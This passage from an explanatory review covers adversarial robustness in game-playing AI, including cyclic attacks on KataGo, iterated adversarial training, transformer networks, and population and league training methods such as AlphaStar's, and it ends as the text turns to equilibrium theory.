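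This adversary had an advantage because its predecessors had trained against every earlier version of the victim. Someone attacking a released program would usually have only the finished version. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more adversaries that never played the first eight victims. They named one "atari", after the Go term for stones that the opponent can capture on the next move, and the other "stall", because it begins by passing.

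| Adversary | Starting point | Win rate with less search by the victim | Win rate with more search by the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth | Eighth adversary | 59% at 4,096 visits | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Atari | Early version of the cyclic adversary that had not yet learned the cyclic attack | 81% at 512 visits | 4% at 4,096 visits |
| Stall | Finished cyclic adversary | 91% at 512 visits | 5% at 4,096 visits |

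The atari and stall adversaries used 600 visits per move, slightly more than the victim's 512, but they weren't winning just by searching more. The stall adversary did equally well with only 64 visits, and the atari adversary won 13% of games with no search at all.

The atari adversary relies on a shape called the bamboo joint, in which two adjacent stones face another two across a narrow gap. The gap contains two empty points. If the opponent plays on one, the owner plays on the other and connects the two pairs, so the joint is normally strong. The adversary gets the victim to build a large ring that includes several of these joints.

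The project's page *Iterated adversarial training* describes one such game. The victim formed its first bamboo joint on move 24 and had a large ring by move 102. The adversary spent more than a hundred moves surrounding it, leaving many of its own stones in atari. At move 217 it threatened to split the joints. The victim connected them at moves 218 and 220, each time leaving fewer empty points next to its own ring. The victim made another mistake at move 222, and the adversary captured everything. The victim could have saved the ring by capturing some of the stones the adversary had left in atari.

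In the game that the page describes, the stall adversary made its first real move on move 9, and it is unclear what it gains by passing until then. The passes may lead to positions unlike those the victim trained on. A victim playing White could win at once by passing too, because White gets extra points for moving second, but one of KataGo's default settings prevents this. Turning the setting off defeats the attack when the adversary plays Black. The researchers expect that an adversary trained with the setting off would have found another ring attack.

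### Variants of one attack

All nine adversaries in the main series won by capturing a ring, but the details changed from round to round, especially the adversary's group of stones inside the ring. Some of these groups contained a ko, a place where the players can take turns capturing single stones, subject to the rule against repeating a position.

| Adversary | How its attack differed |
|---|---|
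| First | A small, safe group inside a ring that has an eye |
| Second | A very large group inside a larger ring |
| Third | A smaller ring, closer to the centre, with less regular shapes |
| Fourth to sixth | A small group at the edge of the adversary's own territory, which the victim enters and cuts off |
| Seventh and eighth | A group containing between one and three kos |
| Ninth | A diamond of four stones, which the victim surrounds with a square |

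A person who knows how to stop one version can almost certainly stop the others despite these differences. But each victim went from winning more than 95% of games against one version to losing many games against the next, at least with little search. Tseng and colleagues conclude that what the victims learned did not carry over smoothly between versions. A victim that had learned the general danger to a ring should not have needed more training every time the stones inside it changed.

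The stall adversary is particularly strong evidence for this conclusion. It passes in the opening, but its ring is much like that of the original cyclic adversary, which the victim had trained against in the first round and could still beat. Only 211 GPU-days of further training turned the original into the stall adversary, which won 91% of games at 512 visits.

Training gave the victims some protection against attacks they had not seen. The "continuous" adversary, which had trained against KataGo's December 2023 network, won only 5% of games against the final victim, although the two had never played each other in training. Resistance to this adversary improved over the first four victims and then levelled off, so the later rounds seem to have added little general protection.

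The ninth adversary was more successful against a network it had never trained against, beating the December 2023 network in 66% of games at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. The two networks had learned to defend their rings in different ways, yet both were vulnerable to the same attack. An attacker who can't train against a program directly might therefore succeed with an adversary trained against a different one.

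All of this evidence comes from win rates, which don't show how the network represents a ring. The victims may have learned a partly general concept of the danger but detected it too late in unfamiliar positions. Deeper search would help with that, and it did help a lot against the atari and stall adversaries.

### The loss of ordinary strength

The final victim was somewhat worse at ordinary Go than the network it started from, which won 66% of their games when both used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues put the difference at 107 Elo points and estimate the victim's rating at 5,017, still more than a thousand points above the highest human rating. The victims from the other rounds were also slightly weaker than the original network.

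This loss is modest if robustness is the main goal, but KataGo's own programme used a much smaller share of attack positions and had no obvious loss of this kind. The adversarial games may not account for the whole loss. To keep the experiment simple, the researchers used only one set of Go rules and switched off several features of KataGo's usual self-play, including handicap games. Either change could have made training less effective.

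A perfect Go player would be both as strong and as robust as possible, so this trade-off reflects how the network was learning rather than a conflict between the two goals.

### Weak rounds and a single run

Some of the nine rounds probably taught the victim very little. The first two adversaries trained against victims using up to 1,024 visits, and the next two against victims using up to 256. Progress then slowed, and the next four reached only between 16 and 64 visits. The fifth, sixth and eighth did especially poorly against victims using 16 or more visits.

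Victims trained with 300 visits per move, so those that faced these weak adversaries would have won nearly all their games from the start. In the last round, the victim's win rate at 300 visits stayed around 97%. Tseng and colleagues say it is unclear whether a victim gains much from training against such weak opponents. Stronger adversaries in the middle rounds might have produced a more robust final victim.

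The ninth adversary beat all of the victims, even at 4,096 visits, so the victims still had weaknesses that the weaker adversaries failed to find. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weaker adversaries got stuck refining the first attack that worked a little. They think the final victim is probably the most robust of the nine.

The starting point of training also seems to have mattered. The atari adversary kept some of the style of the early version it started from, and its progress stalled even though the ninth adversary had found a much stronger attack on the same victim. The researchers expected the stall adversary to do better against deep search because it started from the finished cyclic adversary, but its progress stalled too. Other adversaries in the study also trained only up to 512 visits, and some, like the ninth, kept winning against much deeper search. Longer training may explain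 part of the difference. The starting point doesn't fully explain it, since the "big" adversary also started from a finished cyclic adversary and trained against just one network, yet it beat KataGo's May 2024 network.

Tseng and colleagues ran the nine rounds only once, so we can't tell how much of the outcome was luck. They also made mistakes, such as accidentally adding extra data to the fourth victim's training. They stopped because they had run out of compute, not because the results had settled. A tenth victim would probably have learned to beat the ninth adversary, going by the earlier rounds, but it might have lost to a tenth adversary.

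### Does deeper search make the defence work?

At 512 visits the final victim is far stronger than any human at ordinary Go, yet both new adversaries beat it easily. After about 500 GPU-days of training, including the training of its starting version, the atari adversary won more than 60% of games against the victim at 256 visits. The original cyclic adversary took longer to learn to exploit the undefended network. At this level of search, nine rounds of defence did not increase the training needed to beat the victim.

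The final victim resists attack better at 4,096 visits. The original adversary won 94% of games against undefended KataGo (with the patch against early passing) after roughly 1,200 GPU-days of training. The atari adversary won only 4% against the final victim after 1,401 GPU-days, and none at 8,192 visits. *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the study, says that attacking the defended programs took more compute than attacking the original KataGo. For the final victim, that seems true only when it searches deeply.

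How well this protection works depends on the attacker. An outsider with about a thousand GPU-days and access only to the finished program might well fail at 4,096 visits. But the ninth adversary won most of its games at that setting, and anyone who obtained a copy could use it without repeating the training. Giving the victim 16 times as much search only reduced the adversary's win rate from 59% to 42%. The victim needs more additional search to overcome this adversary than to beat a copy of itself, so it also does poorly on inference-compute robustness.

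News coverage mostly left out these differences in search. Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024) reports that the final adversary won 81% of games, but that was the atari adversary's result at 512 visits. In the same article, Stephen Casper, who led the study of simulated football, calls the research "some of the strongest evidence to date" that it is hard to make advanced models behave reliably. The nine-round experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because it is a single run of one training method and several of its rounds were weak.

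Tseng and colleagues still think that adversarial training could produce a fully robust Go program, because the victims quickly learned to resist each fixed attack. They suggest training against a much larger collection of attacks. Finding new attacks took most of the compute in their experiment, so this would require ways to train varied adversaries with less compute.

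## Does the weakness lie in the network, the search or the training?

Go programs could keep losing to cyclic attacks for at least three reasons. Their neural networks may be unable to evaluate rings of stones accurately, their searches may be too shallow to reach the capture, or their training may include too few examples of rings. Tseng and colleagues tested the network explanation by building a strong Go program around a different kind of network. It lost to cyclic attacks too, so the convolutional networks that KataGo used at the time can't be the whole cause.

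### A local rule for judging safety

In a convolutional network, each layer computes new values for a point on the board from the values at nearby points, so information needs many layers to cross the board. The open-source programs known to be vulnerable all used such networks, and the closed-source ones probably did too. KataGo's developer, David Wu, therefore suggested that these networks learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, which fails on large groups.

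In his interview with Go Magic, Wu gives an example of a rule that works for most groups but not for rings. Players can usually tell whether an eye is real by looking at the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent controls two or more of them, the eye is normally false, because the stones around it are not all connected and the opponent may be able to capture some of them. But in a ring, stones that look separate near the eye can be connected through the rest of the ring. A group with two apparently false eyes can then survive, in a shape called the two-headed dragon, which people also misjudge at first.

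KataGo's network already had a mechanism, added by Wu, that gathers information from the whole board within a single layer. This made the program much stronger, but the cyclic attack still worked, so the problem is not simply that information can't travel far enough. The network could still be using a local rule to judge groups, because a summary of the whole board doesn't necessarily show which stones are connected.

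### Replacing the convolutional network

A vision transformer divides the board into two-by-two squares of points, and in every layer each square can draw information directly from any other, however far away. Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with a 16-layer vision transformer and kept the same inputs, outputs and search. They trained it for 563 GPU-days, using only games that it and two smaller transformers had played against themselves.

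The transformer's estimated rating at 32,768 visits per move is 3,863, just below the human record of 3,877. It reached ninth place on an online Go server, ahead of several KataGo bots, and won two of three games against professionals. The project's page *Vision transformer* attributes the one loss to the Flying Dagger, the difficult opening that KataGo had needed extra training positions to learn. The transformer had not trained on those positions.

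The original cyclic adversary, which had never trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. Even that low rate is unexpected, because this adversary loses to novices and shouldn't beat such a strong program at all. After another 409 GPU-days of training against the transformer, a new version won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, where the transformer's estimated rating is above the human record. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at that setting.

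This adaptation took 73% as much compute as the victim's own training, but the transformer had trained for only a small fraction of the time KataGo had.

Tseng and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network by self-play for comparison. It too was highly vulnerable to the adapted adversary, so the fault this adversary exploits is not peculiar to transformers. However, the convolutional network started losing to the original adversary at a lower level of skill than the transformer did, which suggests that transformers may be slightly more robust at a given strength.

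The transformer was highly vulnerable even on 13 × 13 boards, while KataGo's convolutional network had been vulnerable on boards of 12 × 12 and larger. The researchers also constructed a ring position on an 11 × 11 board that the transformer misjudged at 512 visits. These results suggest that the problem isn't simply that 16 layers are too few to analyse a ring on a full-size board, since the transformer should then do better on smaller boards, where there is less to analyse. The researchers don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

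### A network that did better

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports a larger benefit from ResTNet, a network that mixes convolutional and transformer blocks. The study compared a 10-block ResTNet with a 10-block convolutional network, both trained on a million games between strong human players. Each network played the original cyclic adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring.

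With ResTNet, the attack's overall success rate fell from 70% to 24%. It dropped for each of the 24 positions, although the attack still succeeded half the time from one of them.

The study also measured how well the networks predicted which player would own the rings at the end of the game. On its scale, a confident wrong answer has an error of 4, and a prediction that gives both players equal odds has an error of 1. The convolutional network's average error was 2.58 and ResTNet's was 1.07. ResTNet was confidently wrong much less often, but its average was still no better than if it had predicted equal odds for every ring.

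The two studies tested different things:

| | Vision transformer | ResTNet |
|---|---|---|
| Type of network | Transformer | Convolutional and transformer blocks |
| Training games | Self-play by transformers | Human games |
| Start of the test games | Empty board | Ring already on the board |
| Original adversary's success rate | 2.5% at 512 visits | 24% |
| Adapted adversary's success rate | 78% at 65,536 visits | Not tested |

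The original adversary did worse against the vision transformer than against ResTNet, but against the vision transformer it had to build the ring first, so these rates don't show which network is more robust. An adversary trained against ResTNet might also do much better than 24%. ResTNet was compared with a convolutional network that followed AlphaZero's design, which lacks KataGo's mechanism for gathering information from the whole board, so the improvement over KataGo's own network might be smaller.

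Stronger transformers are now available to test. According to an August 2026 announcement on KataGo's training site, self-play on its main run was switching to transformers, and the strongest network on the site's rating list appears from its name to be a transformer. If these networks prove robust, the reason might be KataGo's training on ring positions rather than the new design. A fair test would be to attack a transformer and a convolutional network trained on the same games.

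### Why deeper search can miss the danger

An unlimited search would eventually find every capture, so more search must help at some point, but a program may not be able to search that much in practice. The 2022 KataGo network still lost most of its games to the cyclic adversary when it used ten million visits per move. According to Wang and colleagues, that is about a hundred times as much search as the developers of ELF OpenGo used in tournament games against professionals.

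Search is inefficient here because it relies on the network that made the mistake. At each position in the tree, a standard version of the search next tries the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's average evaluation so far, P is the probability the policy head gives it, N is the number of visits to the current position, n is the number of those visits in which the search tried this move, and c controls how much the search explores.

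Suppose one move would save KataGo's ring, but the network gives it a probability of 0.001 and an initial evaluation of 0.97. The only alternative is a move elsewhere, with a probability of 0.999 and an evaluation of 0.99. If the exploration constant c is 1, the search makes about 1,900 visits before it first tries the saving move.

To choose the saving move, the search must both try it and discover that the other move loses. The positions leading up to the capture all look like near-certain wins for KataGo, so nothing steers the search towards it. If one visit in four continues along the dangerous line at each step, a capture five moves away gets about one visit in a thousand, and one ten moves away about one in a million. Once the search finds the capture, it returns there more often, because the adversary would choose those moves, and KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning falls.

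In one game on the *Vision transformer* page, the ring was beyond saving at move 283, but the adversary did not capture it until move 335. Pelrine exploited the same delay when he beat the transformer. He made sure his surrounding groups had plenty of empty points next to them, so the program would have to notice the danger early to save its ring.

Attacks that do their damage quickly are easier for search to stop. The gift attack works within a few moves, and its win rate drops sharply when KataGo searches more. Some ring attacks, including the "big" adversary's, still work against much deeper search. The atari adversary also captures a ring but rarely wins at 4,096 visits. In the example Tseng and colleagues analyse, its victim makes the fatal mistake one move before the capture, so a moderately deep search should be able to foresee the capture.

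The original adversary does not win by looking further ahead than KataGo. Wang and colleagues found that it did best with 128 to 600 visits when KataGo used 4,096, and that more visits did not help and may have hurt. The adversary's search models KataGo as moving without searching, so looking further ahead may only compound that error.

Too little search can't be the underlying cause of the weakness, because the network evaluates the ring incorrectly before any search begins. Wang and colleagues conclude that search improves robustness but won't make a program fully robust on its own.

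### Inside KataGo's network

To locate the mistake, Wang and colleagues gave KataGo two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a ring and the other with that ring broken. They compared the network's activations, the values that each layer passes to the next. The activations were fairly similar at layer 25 but differed strongly at layer 26, mostly in a few channels, each of which holds one value for every point on the board.

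They also gave the ring position to a later KataGo network that had trained on such positions. At layer 26, its activations differed from the original network's in much the same channels that breaking the ring had affected, which suggests that these channels are linked to the weakness.

The network evidently responds to whether a ring is closed, so the attack doesn't work simply because the network fails to detect rings. But differences in activations don't show what the channels compute, or whether they cause KataGo to misjudge the ring. Finding out would require altering the channels directly and checking whether KataGo's evaluation changed.

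### Too few rings in training

In the Go Magic interview, Wu attributes the weakness to both the network's rules of thumb and the games it learns from. In his account, rings are so rare in self-play that the network extrapolates from ordinary groups and gets rings wrong.

Adding ring positions to KataGo's training corrected most of the misjudgements, which supports this explanation. The transformer's loss in the Flying Dagger also supports it, because the transformer had no extra training positions there.

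Continuing self-play did not remove the weakness. Tseng and colleagues found that the transformer became vulnerable to the original adversary early in training. Both it and the small convolutional network became more vulnerable with further training, even as the transformer's play grew stronger.

This doesn't prove that self-play made them more exploitable overall. The adversary had learned to beat strong programs, and its traps may not work on an opponent that plays differently. Wang and colleagues similarly found that an adversary that beat KataGo's latest network did poorly against a much earlier one.

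Self-play may not be necessary for the weakness. The convolutional network that ResTNet was compared with learned only from human games, yet the attack succeeded against it 70% of the time. Rings are rare in ordinary human games too, so the shortage of examples may matter more than who played the games. This evidence is limited, because the network was much weaker than KataGo and each game began with the ring already in place.

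But a shortage of rings can't be the whole explanation, because the victims met many rings in the nine rounds of attack and defence and still lost to new versions of the attack. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether the fault lies in AlphaZero-style training, which combines self-play with search, or in deep learning more generally.

The transformer experiment can't show whether the weakness comes from KataGo's training method or from its reliance on deep learning, because the transformer shared both. It does rule out convolutional layers as a necessary cause. Self-play remains a plausible cause, but nobody has isolated its effect. That would require training two copies of the same network with equal compute, one by self-play and the other against more varied opponents, and then attacking both.

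## Does training against a population of exploiters help?

In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) compared agents trained by self-play with agents trained against a population of opponents in two small games, attacking both with new adversaries. The adversaries needed more training to beat the population-trained agents, but still beat them on average. A similar comparison is still missing for Go.

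There are two reasons to expect training against several adversaries to help more than training against one. A victim that trains against a single adversary can learn a narrow counter to it, as the Go victims seem to have done in each of their nine rounds. If several adversaries win in different ways, a counter to one may lose to another, so learning to play soundly may be easier than learning a separate answer to each. A larger population is also more likely to include an attack close to one that a future adversary will find. Both arguments assume that the adversaries differ, since a Go program would learn little more from ten adversaries that had all learned to capture the same ring than from one.

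### Opponents that differ only by chance

Czempin and Gleave kept their method close to self-play to make the comparison fair. The agent they want to protect, the protagonist, faces n opponents. The opponents have the same type of network and the same goal, and differ only in the random seed that sets their starting weights. Czempin and Gleave alternate between training each opponent against a frozen protagonist and training the protagonist against all the frozen opponents.

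Each opponent trains for as many steps as the protagonist, so the opponents don't become weaker as the population grows. With n opponents, the total training is therefore n + 1 times the protagonist's own.

For most settings, Czempin and Gleave trained five victims for 25 million steps each. They then trained three adversaries against each victim for up to 50 million steps.

The first game, Laser Tag, takes place on a grid with obstacles, where two players score points by hitting each other with a light beam. The average adversary began to outscore agents trained by self-play after fewer than 15 million training steps, although some of these agents resisted attack. It generally took longer to outscore agents trained with larger populations, which had 20, 40, 60 or 80 opponents. The adversary needed almost twice as many steps against agents trained with 80 opponents as against those trained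 by self-play, but the gains in robustness became smaller at larger population sizes.

In longer attacks, however, adversaries overtook the population-trained agents on average, while their average score against the self-play agents fell after about 20 million steps. By the end, self-play looked like the safer method. Czempin and Gleave suggest that training an adversary against a self-play agent is less stable, since results against those agents also varied more between runs.

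This doesn't make the self-play agents safe, because an attacker can save the best version of an adversary and ignore what happens later. But it shows that the population only delayed a successful attack, by under 15 million steps. The defender had to train 80 extra agents to get that delay.

### Two opponents were enough in Simple Push

In the second game, Simple Push, a defender and an aggressor move around an area with two landmarks. One landmark is the target, and only the defender knows which. The aggressor scores more when it is close to the target and the defender is far away, so it has to work out the target from the defender's movements. A hostile defender can exploit this by moving in misleading ways.

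Adversaries failed to beat self-play agents in the original game. Czempin and Gleave then added a channel that let each player send one of 50 symbols to the other. The symbols had no effect on the game, so a perfect player would ignore them. With the channel, an adversary playing the defender scored almost twice as much as a normal defender. The attack worked with 50 or more symbols but failed with fewer than 25. This fits the earlier suspicion that victims are easier to attack when the adversary controls more of what they observe.

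Aggressors trained against 2, 4, 8 or 16 defenders were about equally robust, and much more so than the self-play agents. After 25 million steps of training, a new adversary did no better against them than an ordinary defender would. After 50 million, it did slightly better.

Czempin and Gleave think that extra opponents made no difference in Simple Push because it allows only a few broad strategies, while Laser Tag allows more variation. Another possibility is that even slightly more varied opponents are enough to teach an agent to ignore the symbols.

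### The AlphaStar league

AlphaStar, DeepMind's *StarCraft II* program, trained against a much more elaborate population. Players in this game gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and can see only the parts of the map near their own units. Each chooses one of three races, which have different units and buildings.

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) trained twelve agents at the same time in what they call a league. Each agent started as a network trained to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games. Each race had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters, which are training opponents whose only task is to find weaknesses. The league also kept frozen copies of the agents from earlier in training, and after 44 days it contained almost 900 players.

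| | Main agent | Main exploiter | League exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Beat everyone | Beat the current main agents | Find strategies that nobody in the league can beat |
| Opponents | 35% current main agents, 50% all frozen players, 15% past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Current main agents, or their older versions if it is losing badly | All frozen players |
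| When a copy joins the league | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating the whole league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
| Return to the imitation network | Never | Each time a copy joins | 25% of the time when a copy joins |

Only the main agents matter after training, so an exploiter can have glaring weaknesses as long as it exposes one in another agent. Resetting the exploiters makes them more likely to find a new attack instead of refining an old one.

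The exploiters added a lot of variety to the league. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 made up entirely of main agents. They counted a cycle only if each player beat the next at least 70% of the time.

### Choosing opponents by win rate

With hundreds of frozen players, the league needs a rule for choosing each agent's opponents. Playing them all equally often wastes games on weak opponents and can hide a serious weakness in the agent. If one player out of 900 has an attack that always works, losing every game to it lowers the agent's average win rate by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

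AlphaStar instead uses prioritised fictitious self-play. Agent A meets frozen player B with probability

f(P[A beats B]) / Σ_C f(P[A beats C])

where the sum runs over all the candidates C. The function f sets the priorities, and Vinyals and colleagues use two versions:

f_hard(x) = (1 − x)^p

f_var(x) = x(1 − x)

The first favours the opponents that beat the agent most often, and a larger exponent p strengthens this preference. The second favours opponents about as strong as the agent. Here is how the two would divide an agent's games among four opponents, with p set to 2 for illustration.

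| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Share of games under f_hard | Share of games under f_var |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 1% | 21% |
| 50% | 23% | 58% |
| 10% | 76% | 21% |

Main agents normally use f_hard, which pushes them to improve their worst result instead of their average one. This is closer to reducing exploitability, but it covers only the opponents already in the league. Main exploiters and struggling main agents use f_var, because an agent that loses every game has little to learn from.

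### What the exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the league in smaller experiments, using one map and one race. The table shows the Elo rating of the main agents and a score for the whole league. The researchers calculated that score by finding the best possible mix of players from each of two leagues and working out how often one mix would beat the other.

| League | Main agents' rating | League's score |
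|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Both kinds of exploiter helped, but adding each one also made the league bigger, so some of the improvement may come from having more opponents. The ratings come from games against a fixed set of test agents, including 20 early league exploiters. None of the test agents had trained against the agents being rated, so a new adversary trained against the rated agents might have done much better.

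Another experiment compared ways of choosing opponents when training without any exploiters. Self-play alone gave a rating of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 for an even mix of self-play and prioritised opponents. But the self-play agent forgot more. Its win rate against whichever past version was hardest for it to beat averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mix.

The finished AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players on the game's official online ladder. It played under anonymous accounts, so opponents could not easily study it and prepare a strategy against it. Vinyals and colleagues note that these games do not directly measure how well it would resist exploitation by a repeat opponent.

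### Exploiters that fall behind

AlphaStar's main exploiters won less often as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust, but the exploiters may also have become worse at finding weaknesses. A main exploiter goes back to imitating people after every attempt, while the main agent keeps everything it has learned, so the exploiter has more to learn each time.

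Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) ran into this problem in *TStarBot-X* when they built a similar league with far less computing power. Their exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent before the next reset. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained their own copy of AlphaStar for ten days and also found that its exploiters became less effective later in training.

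AlphaStar's games against people suggest that its exploiters missed some weaknesses. According to Huang and colleagues, the published recordings show Grandmasters, players in the game's top division, easily beating AlphaStar with uncommon strategies. One was the cannon rush, an early attack in which a player builds defensive towers near the opponent's base. AlphaStar rarely sent units to see what its opponent was building, so it reacted too late. Vinyals and colleagues had included a cannon rush among the strategies for their test agents, but a trained agent may carry it out less well than a Grandmaster.

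Han and colleagues dealt with the problem by letting some exploiters continue from earlier ones. When one of these exploiters finishes a training period, the next starts from a past exploiter that wins between 20% and 50% of games against the main agent, because it can already beat the main agent in some games but still has room to improve. If no past exploiter falls in that range, the new one starts again from the imitation network. These exploiters remained competitive with the main agent throughout a 57-day run.

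### Making exploiters cheaper to train

An exploiter also learns faster if it gets feedback before the end of the game. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax Exploiter*, take this feedback from the main agent's own network, which estimates how well the game is going for it. After each move, the exploiter receives

r − αγ · max_a Q(s′, a)

where r is the game's ordinary reward, s′ is the next state, and Q(s′, a) is the main agent's estimate of its future reward if it takes action a. The discount factor γ, just below 1, makes later rewards count slightly less, and α sets the weight of the feedback. The exploiter thus earns more for reaching positions that the main agent considers bad for itself.

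Bairamian and colleagues tested this in *For Honor*, a commercial sword-fighting game, with a league of one main agent and one exploiter. An exploiter counted as finished once it won 85% of duels against the frozen main agent. In a run of just over 100 hours, the new method produced 16 finished exploiters, while rewarding exploiters only for winning or losing produced 13. The main agent that trained against the new exploiters won between 66% and 80% of its duels against main agents from three other leagues. All of these agents had stopped training before the duels, so the results don't show how the winner would do against an adversary trained to beat it.

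The method is also limited in finding serious blind spots, because it relies on the main agent's estimates of who is winning. KataGo's estimates showed it winning for almost all of a cyclic attack, so they would have done little to steer an exploiter towards building a ring. Bairamian and colleagues reduce this risk by giving the feedback a small weight, usually 1% or less in their larger games. A Connect 4 agent they trained only on an opponent's faulty estimates lost most of its games.

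Language models may offer another way to generate opponents with little compute. *PolicyEvolve* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write game-playing programs, analyze their losses and revise them. A program joins the population once it wins more than 60% of games against the existing members. Lv and colleagues evaluate the results by win rates and Elo ratings, which don't measure how exploitable the programs are.

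### Diversity or sheer number?

Adding opponents usually adds variety, so the effects of number and variety are hard to separate. In Laser Tag, the opponents differed only in their random seeds, so the only way to increase variety was to add opponents. In Simple Push, training against 16 opponents worked no better than training against two, so increasing the number alone can fail to help.

In another example, from *For Honor*, one league penalised its exploiters each time they were hit. In its best 24-hour run, it finished training more exploiters than the league with win-or-lose rewards, but its main agent won only 33% of duels against that league's main agent. Having more exploiters did not make up for whatever the main agent failed to learn from them. This comparison uses only the best run of each league, so luck may have played a part.

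Han and colleagues tried to increase variety directly. They started some exploiters from networks trained to imitate people using a particular unit or strategy, such as an early attack with workers. In a week-long test, this league produced a stronger main agent than a copy of AlphaStar's league with the same total computing power. But Han's league also had eight exploiters instead of four and used the new rules for resetting them, so the test can't show which change helped.

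Huang and colleagues provide better evidence for diversity because they held the number of exploiters and the computing power constant. They collected 193 strategies from human games, each described mainly by the first 20 units and buildings a player makes. They rewarded an exploiter for following one of these strategies as well as for winning. Some exploiters practised strategies the main agent already won with, to find flaws in how it carried them out. Others practised strategies the main agent performed inaccurately and had therefore explored little.

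The researchers also trained some versions to predict what the opponent was building and rewarded them for scouting. After five days, they played the main agents from all the versions against one another. The table gives each agent's win rate against its hardest opponent.

| Version | Lowest win rate |
|---|---|
| Copy of AlphaStar | 6% |
| Exploiters practise random strategies | 12% |
| Exploiters practise chosen strategies | 21% |
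| Main agent and exploiters predict and scout | 19% |
| Chosen strategies, prediction and scouting | 50% |

Giving the exploiters different strategies helped, and choosing those strategies carefully helped more. Prediction and scouting improved the result by almost as much as the chosen strategies did, and combining them with the chosen strategies worked far better than either approach alone. Some losses evidently came from the agent not noticing what its opponent was doing, and more varied opponents may help little if the agent can't tell them apart.

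To check that the exploiters played differently, Huang and colleagues calculated a diversity score from the units and technologies each one used. The score is the determinant of a table of similarities between exploiters. For two exploiters with similarity s, it equals 1 − s², so it is zero if they play identically and one if they have nothing in common. The improved league scored 0.229 and the copy of AlphaStar 0.002. The training rewarded practicing particular strategies, not the score itself.

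After ten days, Huang and colleagues also tested the two main agents against every player from both leagues. The improved agent won 84% of its games on average, compared with 70% for the copy of AlphaStar. Against their hardest opponents, the improved agent won 44% and the copy won 1%. This test somewhat favours the improved agent because it had already trained against the stronger exploiters in its own league, while the copy had not.

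Three professional players then each played 20 games against the improved agent after it had trained for 50 days, and the researchers encouraged them to look for weaknesses. The agent won 32 of the 60 games. Its win rate fell as the professionals learned how it played, which suggests that they were finding weaknesses, but none found a strategy that won every time.

### Fresh exploiters in Street Fighter

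*FightLadder* (2024), later reprinted in the thesis *Reinforcement Learning*, tested league training more directly in the fighting game *Street Fighter II*. It compared five ways of training two agents that both play the same character, then trained new exploiters against the best agents from each method.

The league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each side of the screen. Another method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), builds a population by repeatedly adding a best response to an equilibrium mix of its current members. Fictitious self-play trains against all past opponents equally. In independent learning, two agents train against each other, and in the two-speed version one of them learns much more slowly. The comparison also included an agent trained only against the game's built-in opponent.

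The table gives results for the left and right players separately. A higher exploiter win rate means a weaker defence.

| Training method | Best Elo rating (left / right) | Fresh exploiter's win rate (left / right) |
|---|---|---|
| League | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |
| PSRO | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| Independent learning | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
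| Independent, two speeds | 1,080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Built-in opponent only | Not rated | 99% / 99% |

The league's agents trained for roughly 14 times as many steps as those from independent learning and had much higher ratings, but new exploiters beat both almost every time. Most of the two-player methods did slightly better than training against the built-in opponent, though each figure averages only three attacks. People could also beat the trained agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as staying defensive and kicking low at the right moment.

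These results are consistent with the benefit in Laser Tag, where a larger population made attacks slower. The *Street Fighter* exploiters trained until they stopped improving, and the study compares only their final win rates, so a league might still have increased the training an exploiter needed to beat the agents.

The *Street Fighter* agents were also much less accomplished than AlphaStar. The game's built-in opponent was rated higher than every trained agent on the right side and every one except the league's on the left. A larger league might produce agents that are harder to exploit, but Vinyals and colleagues did not report training new adversaries against AlphaStar's finished main agents.

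## Can an agent be trained towards an unexploitable equilibrium?

Training against a population prepares an agent only for the kinds of opponent in it. An equilibrium policy would be safe against every opponent, including adversaries that nobody has trained yet, and several methods try to reach one directly. Some of them provably do so in games small enough to write out in full. In large games, the proofs depend on conditions that neural networks rarely meet, and most of the evidence that these methods work comes from fairly short attacks and from matches against people.

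### What equilibrium play guarantees

Let (μ\*, ν\*) be a Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, and let v be the value of the game, V(μ\*, ν\*). The second player can't push the first player's score below v by abandoning ν\*, so μ\* scores at least v against every opponent. No other policy has a better worst case, because the second player can always reply with ν\*, and nothing scores more than v against that. So for every policy μ,

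min_ν V(μ, ν) ≤ V(μ, ν\*) ≤ v = min_ν V(μ\*, ν)

The same argument with the roles reversed shows that ν\* holds every opponent to v at most. Putting the two together gives

max_μ min_ν V(μ, ν) = v = min_ν max_μ V(μ, ν)

This is the minimax theorem, which holds for every finite game of this kind. An attacker gains nothing from knowing μ\* in full.

An approximate equilibrium protects nearly as well as an exact one. If neither player can gain more than ε by switching policies, each policy's exploitability is at most 2ε.

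The guaranteed score may still be low. In a lopsided game such as *You Shall Not Pass*, one side might lose most of the time even with perfect play. Equilibrium play may also do little to punish a bad opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who throws each shape a third of the time only breaks even against someone who always throws rock.

### Fictitious play

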